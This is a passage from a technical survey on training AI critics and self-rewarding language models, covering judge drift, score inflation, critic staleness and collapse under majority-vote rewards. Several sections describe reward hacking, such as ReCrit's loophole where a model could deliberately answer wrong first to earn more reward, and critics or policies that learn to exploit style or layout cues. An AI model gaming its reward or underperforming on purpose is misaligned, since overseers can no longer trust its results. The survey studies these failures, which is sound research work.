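An explanation's overall quality is the cube root of S × C × D. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63, so a serious failure on one score lowers the result more. When every sampled judgement of a question has the correct verdict, DeCert pairs the best explanation with the worst and trains on the pair using DPO. The critic would learn nothing from these judgements if it were trained on verdicts alone.

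A judge based on Qwen3-8B averaged 64.1% accuracy across two benchmarks with DeCert, compared with 60.9% when trained on verdicts alone. This gain is measured against outside labels. But models still extract the claims, check the evidence and list the important differences, and the explanation scores could contain the graders' mistakes.

### Inventing faults or approving everything

A critic that reports every suspicion will catch many errors but also invent many, while one that approves everything will do neither. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off in CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, and making it search more thoroughly tended to increase both kinds of report. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported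 fewer that didn't exist.

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) dealt with a critic that approved too much. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model writes a short critique and a label of correct or incorrect after each step of its reasoning. It first learned to imitate critiques from GPT-5, then trained with reinforcement learning. The critique reward was 1 if the label on the final answer was right. Only the critique text received this reward, so the model couldn't earn it by writing obviously wrong answers that were easy to judge.

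The next table shows the results in percentages. The last two columns come from adding up the published counts across five mathematics tests. For individual steps, "wrong" means that GPT-5 mini marked the step wrong.

| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong | Rejected steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8 | 11.4 | 69 | 59 |
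| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 95.7 | 21.2 | 74 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 89.8 | 42.6 | 74 | 49 |

The critique reward doubled the share of wrong answers that the model rejected. The paper reports no evidence of reward hacking, partly because the final model rejected 21% of answers, when 29% were wrong, and 23% of steps, when 19% were wrong. It also gives an example of the model spotting a false calculation.

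About half of the steps the model rejected were correct, a larger share than before the critique reward, so similar percentages don't show that it rejected the right steps. On one test, the researchers repeated the check with labels from Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model that marked far fewer steps as wrong. The published rates imply that, by those labels, nearly three quarters of the rejected steps were correct.

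The critic became better at catching errors in both answers and steps. False alarms became a larger share of its rejections only for steps, where no known answer checked the labels. This is not necessarily cheating, since a more sensitive critic usually raises more false alarms. But the reward leaves critiques of individual steps open to the problem that DeepSeek identified, and the evidence against hacking comes from only one small model and one training run.

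### Separating repairs from damage

A model also has to decide what to do with criticism of its own work. A reward based only on the final answer gives the same credit for repairing a wrong answer as for keeping a right one. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, set four separate rewards instead:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
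| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Between its two answers, the model receives a scripted comment that challenges the first answer, asks the model to check it, or expresses support. The comments contain no new evidence, and their tone doesn't depend on whether the first answer is right, so the model can't rely on tone to decide whether to change its answer.

These rewards make the model more cautious about changing its answer. Suppose its first answer has a 40% chance of being right, and changing it would repair a wrong answer 80% of the time. A change then has a 48% chance of repairing the answer and a 40% chance of spoiling it, so a reward for the final answer alone would favour the change. With ReCrit's rewards, a change is worthwhile only if repair is at least about 1.45 times as likely as damage. Here it is 1.2 times as likely, so the model should keep its answer.

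The table also has a possible loophole. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. ReCrit reduces this incentive by applying the training update mainly to the second answer.

On chemistry, biology and earth science questions, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model. The full system also trains a separate module to settle the final answer, so the gain doesn't come from the four rewards alone. In the comparison experiments, a reward for the final answer improved the second answer little over the first. ReCrit trains a model to respond to criticism but doesn't test whether the model can write accurate criticism itself.

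### Judging by way of one's own answer

Another approach is to train the critic to solve the problem as well as judge it. *PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images and videos of physical tasks. As in commit-first judging, the critic writes its own answer before it compares two responses, but PhyCritic also trains it to get that answer right. The critic first practises on questions with known answers, and then earns separate rewards for answering correctly and for choosing the better response.

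In one example, a video shows someone cooking vegetables, and the critic has to judge two suggestions for the next step. It first works out that the tray is already in the oven and the door is closed, so the next step is to press the start button. It can then reject the suggestion to push the tray in. Xiong and colleagues report that PhyCritic outperformed all the open models of similar size that they tested, on both physical tasks and more general tests of judging.

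The known answers make it harder for the critic to earn the full reward by guessing which response is better. But PhyCritic adds a reward for solving the problem to a reward for choosing the better response, and neither depends on whether the verdict follows from the critic's own answer. The prompt tells the critic to use that answer as a reference, but a critic that solved the problem correctly and then chose the better response because of its style would still receive both rewards.

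## Why do a critic's standards drift during training?

A critic's standards can change even if it isn't exploiting a loophole in its reward. In self-critique, a model often uses the same weights to write answers and to judge them, so a training step meant to improve the answers also changes the critic. If the average score then rises, the answers may have improved or the critic may have become more lenient.

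### Moving critics and stale critics

A developer can detect critic drift by keeping a fixed set of answers and having the critic score them again after each round. Since the answers stay the same, a change in the scores means the critic's standards have changed.

A frozen critic always passes this test, but it can still become stale, or less useful, as the policy changes and starts to make different mistakes. Suppose a critic was trained on answers from a model that failed to carry digits. Once the model has learned to carry, most of its remaining errors may come from misreading the question, which the critic wasn't trained to detect. Rescoring old answers won't reveal that the critic is stale, so the developer needs new answers and outside labels for them.

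Some researchers also use "drift" to mean staleness. *PromptOps* (2026) defines "judge drift" as what happens when, as the cases change, a fixed judge agrees less with the human standard it should apply.

A critic's cut-off for accepting responses can also become outdated while the critic still ranks them well. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) applied a frozen critic to 1,024 new responses at each of several points in training and measured how often it scored a good response above a bad one. In healthy runs, this rate showed no significant trend. But the best cut-off between good and bad scores moved between 0.33 and 0.64, while the cut-off in use was about 0.52, so the critic accepted too many responses at some points and too few at others. Its ranking got significantly worse in only one run, in which the share of responses that the policy finished fell from 36% to 2%. By then the critic was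 judging mostly unfinished responses, which were unlike anything in its own training.

### One model in three roles

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, gives the clearest record of a critic's standards drifting during training. The researchers thought self-rewarding training would soon stall because it trained the model to answer but not to judge, so they also had the model act as a meta-judge, grading its own judgements. The meta-judge had no labelled judgements to learn from, unlike DeepSeek's later meta-verifier, which learned from experts' grades.

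The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and first trained it on answers that people had ranked, so that it could act as a judge. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The first two rounds had these steps:

1. As the actor, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. As the judge, it wrote 11 judgements of each answer, each with a score out of five. The average became the answer's score, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer formed a pair for DPO.
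3. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose 11 scores varied most. As the meta-judge, the model compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
4. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings formed a second DPO pair, which trained the judging.

The researchers expected the meta-judge to favour judgements in one position, so they gave less weight to wins in that position. If the judgement shown first won 60% of comparisons, a win in the first position counted 0.4 and a win in the second counted 0.6. They also dropped pairs in which the winning judgement was too long. They made no similar correction for the score a judgement gave.

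### How the scores rose

When two judgements of the same answer gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second, after one round of training. In the second round, the quality of the reasoning can hardly have affected the choice. Position bias also grew. When the two scores were the same, the meta-judge chose the first judgement 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second.

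The model's initial preference for high scores probably set off a feedback loop. If the winning judgement is usually the more generous one, DPO makes generous judgements more probable. The researchers also chose the answers whose scores varied most, where generous and strict judgements differ most. They never trained the model directly as a meta-judge, so its growing preference for high scores was a side effect of training it in the other two roles.

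To see how the judge had changed, the researchers had successive versions of it score answers written by the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 over two rounds. Because the same model wrote the answers each time, better answers can't explain the rise. The judge also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric called for whole numbers. The researchers say these finer scores help separate good answers, but they list the crowding of scores near the maximum as a limitation because it made further improvement hard to detect.

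Scores that crowd near the maximum can also weaken the training signal. *GRRM* (2026) describes judges of machine translation that score one candidate at a time and often give the maximum. If nearly every candidate in a group gets full marks, GRPO has few score differences to train on. *GRRM* proposes having the judge assess the candidates as a group.

Meta-Rewarding stopped training the judge after the second round and reports that the remaining position bias had prevented further improvement. In the last two rounds, it trained the model only on pairs of answers.

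### Why the answers still improved

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Adjusted for length, the win rate was 22.9% for the original Llama model and 39.4% for the final model. The table compares Meta-Rewarding, in percentages, with a version that trained only on pairs of answers in all four rounds. "Agreement" is how often the judge agreed with human rankings of other answers.

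| Round | Win rate, judge trained | Win rate, answers only | Agreement, judge trained | Agreement, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 57.7 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 66.6 | 64.1 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| 4 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

A generous judge can still produce useful training pairs, because DPO depends only on which answer is better. If the judge adds 0.6 to every score, the best and worst answers stay the same. Score inflation becomes harmful when many answers reach the maximum and the judge's scores no longer distinguish them. Averaging 11 judgements helped preserve small differences.

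The answers could also improve without the judge improving. The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and ended almost exactly where it started. But a judge that agrees with people 63% of the time can still improve the answers, because most of its choices match the ones people would make.

Most of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. Initial training on human rankings added about 2.5 points to the win rate, training on self-scored answers added another 10, and the meta-judge added 4. In the third round, the meta-judge's advantage was only 0.6 points. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

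When the researchers replaced the self-judge with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. They suspect that the separate model preferred long answers. A critic that doesn't share the policy's weights can still have the wrong standards.

GPT-4 made the comparisons behind the win rates, so they don't show that people liked the answers more. The judge kept changing after its own training stopped, because training on answers alters the weights that the judge uses. In the answers-only version, its agreement with people changed in every round, for example falling from 64.1% to 60.2% between the second and third. Some of this movement may be chance, since the test had only 190 prompts.

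### What later work found

Silva and colleagues note that Meta-Rewarding's gains slow in later rounds, and suggest this happened because the model's answers had become too different from human-written ones, which would be a form of staleness. But the researchers stopped training the judge at the same point, so the published results can't separate the two explanations.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a model that judges individual steps of mathematical reasoning. The model was trained on judging examples at the start but not in later rounds. Both the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions still judged well at the end. So drift doesn't always ruin a self-judge, though a step in a calculation may be easier to judge consistently than an answer's helpfulness.

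*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses the same five-point prompt as Meta-Rewarding, where the scale caused trouble. A judge whose average score is already 4.7 has little room to give better responses higher scores.

### When a critic learns from its own estimates

A critic can drift even when the policy doesn't change. Value functions, the older kind of critic, often learn by moving their estimate for one state towards their estimate for the next. This can make the estimates drift, as in a two-state example adapted from one that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy studied in the 1990s.

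The first state always leads to the second, and there is no reward anywhere, so both true values are zero. The critic has a single adjustable number, w. It values the first state at w and the second at 2w. Let g be the discount (how much a future reward counts compared with an immediate one) and a the step size. When the critic updates the first state, its target is g × 2w, so the error is 2gw − w, and the new value is

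w + a(2gw − w) = w × [1 + a(2g − 1)]

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.95, each update multiplies w by 1.09, so after 50 updates w has grown by a factor of 1.09⁵⁰, or about 74. Each update is meant to bring the first state's value closer to the second's, but both depend on w, so the update raises the second value by more than the first and the gap between them grows.

This happens only because the critic never updates the second state. If the second state ends the episode, its target is zero, and an update there multiplies w by 1 − 4a, or 0.6. Each pair of alternating updates to the two states then multiplies w by 1.09 × 0.6, or about 0.65, and the estimate shrinks towards the correct value.

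Freezing the target helps less. If the critic computes its target from a frozen copy of w for 50 updates, w grows by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 74. But w grows by about the same factor again each time the developer replaces the frozen copy with the new w and repeats the process, so after ten periods it has grown by a factor of about 600. Freezing slows the growth, but training still lacks the information that the second state is worth nothing.

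Critics that write text share two features with the example. In Meta-Rewarding, the judge's new standard comes from its old one, with no outside labels to correct it. Training on one answer can also change the scores of others, because all the model's judgements depend on the same weights.

This arithmetic doesn't carry over to text critics. A score out of five can't grow 74-fold, so a text critic's scores pile up at the maximum. A text critic also doesn't usually predict its own next score, and DPO has no equivalent of the discount g. No known formula predicts from a text critic's settings whether its scores will inflate.

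A closer parallel is a language model rewarded according to its own probabilities. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. The ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), where β limits how far training can move the model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 1, this squares the odds between any two answers. If one answer starts out 1.5 times as probable as another, the ratio grows to 2.25 after one round, about 5 after two and about 26 after three. Training therefore favours the answer that started out more probable, whether or not it is right.

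### A cancer treatment that stopped working

Value critics can fail in more realistic settings, though it is harder to show that drift is the cause. Dimitrov and Spigler (*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, 2026) simulated a tumour with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. A cure meant keeping the tumour below 5% of its maximum size for 200 days, with resistant cells in the minority. They wrote a reference treatment that waits while competition reduces the resistant cells, gives the full dose, and then continues at a quarter dose.

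A neural network that imitated this treatment cured the tumour in all 30 test runs. Dimitrov and Spigler then continued its training with soft actor-critic, a method in which a value critic guides the policy. The cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 training steps. It collapsed at all five settings they tried for the method's exploration bonus, with a different actor-critic algorithm, and with a penalty for departing from the original policy.

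The critic from one collapsed run assigned a higher value to the dose the collapsed policy would give than to the reference dose in 96% of states along the reference treatment's successful course. Across ten other starting conditions, the average was 94.8%.

This is weaker evidence of a faulty critic than it looks, because soft actor-critic trains the policy to choose the doses that the critic values most, so the two should agree after training whatever caused the collapse. The critic estimates the outcome of taking one action and then following the current policy. A single good dose followed by months of the collapsed policy wouldn't cure the tumour, so a low value for that dose may even have been correct. Dimitrov and Spigler acknowledge that the result is consistent with critic-driven drift but doesn't prove it. Checking earlier critics from the same run could show whether the critic's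 ranking of doses changed before the policy did.

The experiment better supports having an outside reference. The collapsed policy kept the tumour stable with few resistant cells, so it would have looked competent next to a simple dosing rule. Only a comparison with the known cure showed that training had made it worse.

### Updating the critic along with the policy

One remedy for staleness is to train the critic as the policy changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a system that does this for agents that shop online, carry out household tasks, run simulated science experiments and search for information.

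The policy first attempts a task, and an outside reward model scores the attempt. The critic, a separate model that starts from the same base as the policy, sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The policy tries again with each critique, and the reward model scores the new attempts. GRPO then trains the policy on the new scores and the critic on the improvement that each critique produced. With s for the score before the critique, s′ for the score after it and both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

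ln[ (1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1) ]

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic a reward of about 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. This encourages the critic to look for small faults in good attempts, which become more important as the policy improves. A critique that makes the attempt worse earns a negative reward.

Li and colleagues compared ECHO with a version that had a frozen critic and with ordinary GRPO, which used no critiques. The table gives the scores for a 4-billion-parameter model.

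| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Information search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

On average, the frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with averages of 74.1 without a critic, 73.0 with a frozen one and 79.0 with an updated one. In both models, the frozen critic hurt performance most in the science experiments.

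Staleness may not explain the whole difference. If Li and colleagues froze the critic at the start, as their description suggests, it never learned to write useful critiques for these tasks. To isolate staleness, they could train a critic for half of the run and then freeze it. The shopping results do fit their explanation, since the frozen critic helped early in training and the gains slowed later. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the policy's failures at different stages, and found that the most common kinds of failure changed.

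ECHO's critic can change without drifting from the task, because its reward depends on scores that neither the critic nor the policy produces. Li and colleagues warn that a biased reward model would mislead both. The risk is greater in writing tasks, which have no official score. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) updates the critic and policy in turn on such tasks, with the language model gpt-oss-120B supplying the critic's reward. If that judge never changes, it could itself become stale.

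### Freezing the critic between updates

Updating a critic too often could make its standards unstable. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, argue that if the critic changes at every step, the same reasoning may receive a high reward at one step and a low one at the next. Their model answers questions about sound recordings, and a frozen copy of it judges the reasoning. Every 200 steps, the current model replaces the copy, but only if its accuracy on a batch of training questions at least matches the old critic's.

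For each question, the model writes eight answers and the critic compares them in pairs. An answer's reward from the critic is its average result, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The model also receives a separate reward throughout for matching the known answer. Fan and colleagues varied how often they replaced the critic and measured accuracy on 1,000 new questions.

| Critic | Accuracy (%) |
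|---|---|
| None, known answers only | 74.6 |
| Replaced every 50 steps | 74.6 |
| Replaced every 100 steps | 75.6 |
| Replaced every 200 steps | 76.1 |
| Replaced every 500 steps | 76.0 |
| Replaced every 1,000 steps | 75.1 |
| Different model, never replaced | 75.1 |

As Fan and colleagues predicted, accuracy was highest at an intermediate update interval. But the scores differed by at most 1.5 points, or 15 of the 1,000 questions, and a score of 76% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. They also trained each version only once and used this same test to choose the 200-step interval. Replacing the critic every 50 steps brought no benefit but did no measurable harm, so the experiment doesn't show that frequent updates cause instability. Li and Shi's frozen self-critic showed that freezing a critic doesn't guarantee safety.

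Comparing answers in pairs protects against the inflation in Meta-Rewarding. If the critic's verdicts are consistent, every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5 and more lenient judging can't raise it. But the critic can still come to favor a particular style. Phrases that explicitly justify an answer appeared in 22.2% of the model's reasoning, compared with 3.5% for the version without a critic. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that counting phrases measures wording, not whether the reasoning is correct.

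Their safeguard has a similar gap, because it tests how well the new model answers but not how well it judges. Llama's answers improved in every round of Meta-Rewarding while the scores it gave inflated, so each new judge could have passed a check on answers alone. A better safeguard would also test the new critic on a fixed set of comparisons with human labels. Fan and colleagues did ask three human annotators to check four of the critic's judgements, and the annotators agreed with all of them, but four cases are too few to reveal gradual drift.

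### Comparing with expert answers

A critic's standards can't drift as far if it always has a good answer for comparison. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method in which one model is both policy and critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, without being told which is which. It earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer.

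As the policy improves, the two answers become hard to tell apart. A critic forced to choose between them would be guessing, so it would reward or punish the policy at random. RARO therefore lets the critic declare a tie. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, it should choose an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. When every attempt ends in a tie, all the attempts earn the same reward, so GRPO does not update the policy.

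Cai and colleagues also keep old answers and continue to train the critic on them so that it can still recognise earlier mistakes. They tested each part of the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without it.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
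| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No old answers | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of allowing ties is uncertain. Removing the old answers lowered performance by almost 6 points. This is stronger evidence and suggests that forgetting is a problem for a critic that changes during training. Sharing weights between policy and critic did no measurable harm here.

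With a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO scored 57.5% on the same kind of problems, compared with 49.3% for the best other method that didn't check answers and 66.2% for training with a program that did. In poetry, where no program can check the result, GPT-5 chose RARO's poem over the expert's in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% for a model trained only to imitate expert poems.

Expert answers limit the critic's drift but don't remove every shortcut. The critic is rewarded for recognising the expert's answers, so it could rely on layout or vocabulary, and the policy would then learn to copy those. A policy that wrote better answers than the expert could also lose reward if the critic recognised them as different from the expert's.

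### Refreshing the critic on checkable tasks

Moonshot doesn't need an expert answer for each essay prompt because it keeps updating Kimi K2's critic on checkable tasks. On those tasks, the updates address both drift and staleness, because the critic sees the policy's latest mistakes and learns from correct labels.

Essays can fail in ways that don't arise in arithmetic, so a critic might learn to recognise the policy's newest algebra mistakes and still give increasingly high scores to long introductions. To test whether the benefit reaches writing, Moonshot could train the same policy twice, once with a frozen critic and once with a critic that it refreshes on mathematics and code. People could then compare the essays from both versions and check whether the refreshed critic still ranks a fixed set of old essays as they do.

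## Does self-reference make collapse inevitable?

Known answers keep Kimi K2's critic accurate on at least some tasks. Without them, a model can judge its work only by its own standard. There are two separate arguments that such a loop must eventually fail. The statistical argument is that if training treats a model's most frequent answers as right, it will make those answers more common even when they are wrong. The logical argument comes from theorems about whether formal systems can state or prove facts about their own correctness. Both arguments involve self-reference, but they have different premises and different remedies.

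### How a majority vote locks in an answer

The simplest self-made reward doesn't need a judge. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Tan and colleagues used this reward in their arithmetic experiments. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) present a proposition that, as training continues under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

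Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. Each training step multiplies the most common answer's probability by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 1. After one step, the first wrong answer has 0.40 × 1.65 = 0.66 out of a total of 1.26, so its probability rises to 52%.

| Step | Wrong leader | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
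|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

At the start, 16 attempts would almost certainly include the right answer. After ten steps, they would include it only 9% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would rarely have a right answer to choose.

The same process can still raise a model's average accuracy. Suppose the right answer is the model's most likely answer, at 40%, on 60 out of 100 questions and its second most likely, at 35%, on the other 40. The model's accuracy is 38% before training and about 60% after ten steps, because it now nearly always gives the answer that was most likely at the start. The reward approaches its maximum on all 100 questions, including the 40 that the model now almost always gets wrong. The average accuracy alone doesn't show that the model got worse on those 40.

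### What the proof assumes

The proposition describes a simplified model of training, and real training departs from it in several ways.

The proof gives each answer its own adjustable number, so training on one question has no effect on any other. It also assumes that the winner of each vote is the model's most likely answer, which a small sample doesn't guarantee. With three attempts per question and random tie-breaking, the wrong answer that leads in the example would win only 42% of votes, and the right answer would win 35%. A few chance wins early in training could make the right answer the most likely one.

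The proof also assumes that the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak. If the penalty has coefficient β and the leader always earns a reward of 1, training ideally multiplies the leader's original weight by e^(1/β) only once. With β = 2 this factor is e^0.5, so the leader would stop at 52% however long training went on. The example reaches 99% because each step starts from the latest model. In practice the penalty is usually far too weak to matter. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in their experiments, which would allow a factor of e^10,000.

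Finally, the proposition concerns the limit of long training, and developers may stop well before that. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reports results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after one pass through the training data. On 500 competition problems, the model scored 67.8% after training on majority votes, 67.4% after training on known answers with GRPO, and 68.2% with the reward that Zhang and colleagues propose in the paper. Their method checks which final answer the model finds most likely at each stage of its working, and rewards solutions that point to their own answer early and consistently. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the three rewards are within sampling error.

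### From lock-in to a crash

Lock-in alone should make accuracy level off as the model settles on the answer that led at the start for each question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) instead describes training on self-made rewards as succeeding early and then collapsing, with different methods failing in different ways.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recorded this pattern in *Co-rewarding* with three such rewards. One was the majority vote, and the other two favoured confident text, measured by "self-certainty" or by low entropy. Entropy is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words. They trained on two different sets of questions and tracked accuracy on 5,000 competition problems. Accuracy collapsed with all three rewards, whichever training set they used.

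In one problem, the models had to simplify a nested fraction to m/n and give m + n. The model trained on majority votes correctly found 109/33 and the sum 142, but then gave 0 as its answer. The model trained for low entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

Lock-in on a single question can't easily explain the 0, since a model that can work out 142 would be unlikely to start with 0 as its most common answer. A better explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every question, so if 0 wins the vote on a few, training may make it more likely on others, where it can then win too. If the model answers 0 to everything, its answers always match and it earns the full reward.

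Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, saw something similar in a simpler setting. They trained a small Qwen model to answer 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The model settled on the same letter for most of the questions, and some of its answers switched to another letter after they had settled. Neither should happen if training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others.

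Co-rewarding is meant to prevent the crash without known answers. One version uses a larger model to rephrase each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. Another version takes its labels from a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the model's own past weights. Early in training, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each step, and by the end it moves 0.01%. A third version combines the two by taking labels from the teacher's votes on the rephrased questions.

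The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics questions.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.2 | 71.2 |
| Known answers | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| Self-certainty | 44.8 | 68.4 |
| Low entropy | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Majority vote | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| Vote on rephrased question | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| Teacher's vote | 91.9 | 77.8 |
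| Teacher's vote on rephrased question | 90.5 | 79.2 |

The rephrasing version stayed stable on one training set but collapsed on DAPO-14k. *Co-rewarding* suggests that its questions may be harder to rephrase in varied ways. Another possible reason is that answering 0 to every question still earns full marks, because the answers to both wordings match.

The teacher version stayed stable on both sets. If the current model starts to answer 0, the teacher still votes for the old answers, so answering 0 gets no reward until the teacher starts doing it too. But the teacher comes from the model's own weights, and where both favour the same wrong answer, training still reinforces it. The curves cover only a few hundred steps, so a slower collapse remains possible.

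The GSM8K scores probably exaggerate what the model learned. Before training, it scored 26.2% on GSM8K's school mathematics but 71.2% on much harder competition problems, which suggests that it often failed to put its answers in the expected format. A model can learn a format without being told which answers are right. On MATH-500, where format seems to have mattered less, training with known answers still led to a score more than four points higher than the best alternative did.

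### How much exploration prevents collapse?

Developers can also oppose lock-in directly by rewarding variety, which researchers call "exploration". Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong exploration has to be. In their basic model, each answer's reward is the probability that another attempt agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls all answers towards equal probability.

Suppose ten possible answers each have a probability of 10%, and the probability of one rises by a small amount δ. The reward pushes it up further at a rate of δ/10, and exploration pulls it back at a rate of cδ. The answers stay spread out only if c is greater than 1/10. With n equally likely answers, this lower boundary is 1/n.

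A model that has already settled on one answer is harder to move. Exploration is certain to spread it out again only when c is greater than n/(4(n − 1)), which is 0.278 for ten answers. This gives three regimes:

- Below 0.1, the model always ends up committed to one answer. At c = 0.09, for example, the leader settles at about 91%.
- Between 0.1 and 0.278, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the other nine answers are equally likely, a leader that starts at 20% takes over unless c exceeds 0.178. For a leader that starts at 40%, c has to exceed 0.267.
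- Above 0.278, the model always ends up with all the answers equally likely.

Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. The boundaries also depend on the reward. Hwang and Hwang put them at 0.363 and 0.766 when the reward is a majority vote among 16 attempts.

The drawback of the top regime is that a model that gives every answer equally often is useless. A bonus for rare answers is more practical, and how strong it must be depends on where the developer adds it. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree. The majority reward gives each of the seven 1 more than the eighth. A bonus of c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share gives the eighth c × ln 7, or 1.95c, more than each of the others. The rare answer earns the higher total reward if c is above 0.51.

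GRPO complicates this because it divides rewards by their spread within the group. In a group split seven to one, the spread is only 0.33, so the division turns the majority's lead of 1 into 3. A developer who adds the bonus after this division needs c above 1.55 to reverse a near-collapse, or about 1.4 to prevent one.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with c set to 0.6 on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in percentages. A problem counts as collapsed if at least 95% of the attempts that reach an answer give the same one. In the last column, a separate model trained to score reasoning chose one of 32 attempts.

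| Training | Collapsed problems | Single attempt right | At least one of 32 right | Chosen attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 35.4 | not given | 60.3 |
| Majority vote | 66–79 | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Majority vote, bonus before division | 0–2 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

With the same bonus added after the division, 62% to 77% of problems collapsed, about as many as with no bonus. This supports the calculation, although Hwang and Hwang used one model family and only 200 training steps.

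Preventing collapse also removed nearly all the improvement in single attempts, because that improvement had come from concentrating on the leading answer. When an outside scorer could choose among attempts, the untrained model did best.

Exploration of this kind can't turn a wrong majority into a right one either. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their single-question model, any method that treats all answers alike leaves them in the same order of probability. In the earlier example, exploration could stop the right answer from falling to 0.6%, but couldn't lift it above the wrong answer that began at 40%. Changing the order takes either information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a verifier's verdict, or some effect of training on other questions.

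### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It offers mathematical guarantees that self-rewarding training succeeds, and describes the process as a safeguard against collapse. The guarantees rest on these premises:

- The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it.
- In each round, the model trains on n examples, each made up of a prompt and two responses from the current model.
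- The set of models that training can reach includes the ideal solution to each round's training problem.
- The penalty weight β is no larger than about 1/√n.
- On every prompt and in every round, the model gives its favourite response a probability of at least some c greater than zero.
- On every prompt and in every round, the favourite leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin.

If these premises hold, the final model gives its own top-ranked response a probability close to 1 on nearly all prompts. The share of exceptions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Neither the premises nor the result involves correctness, so a model that became certain of a wrong answer would count as a success.

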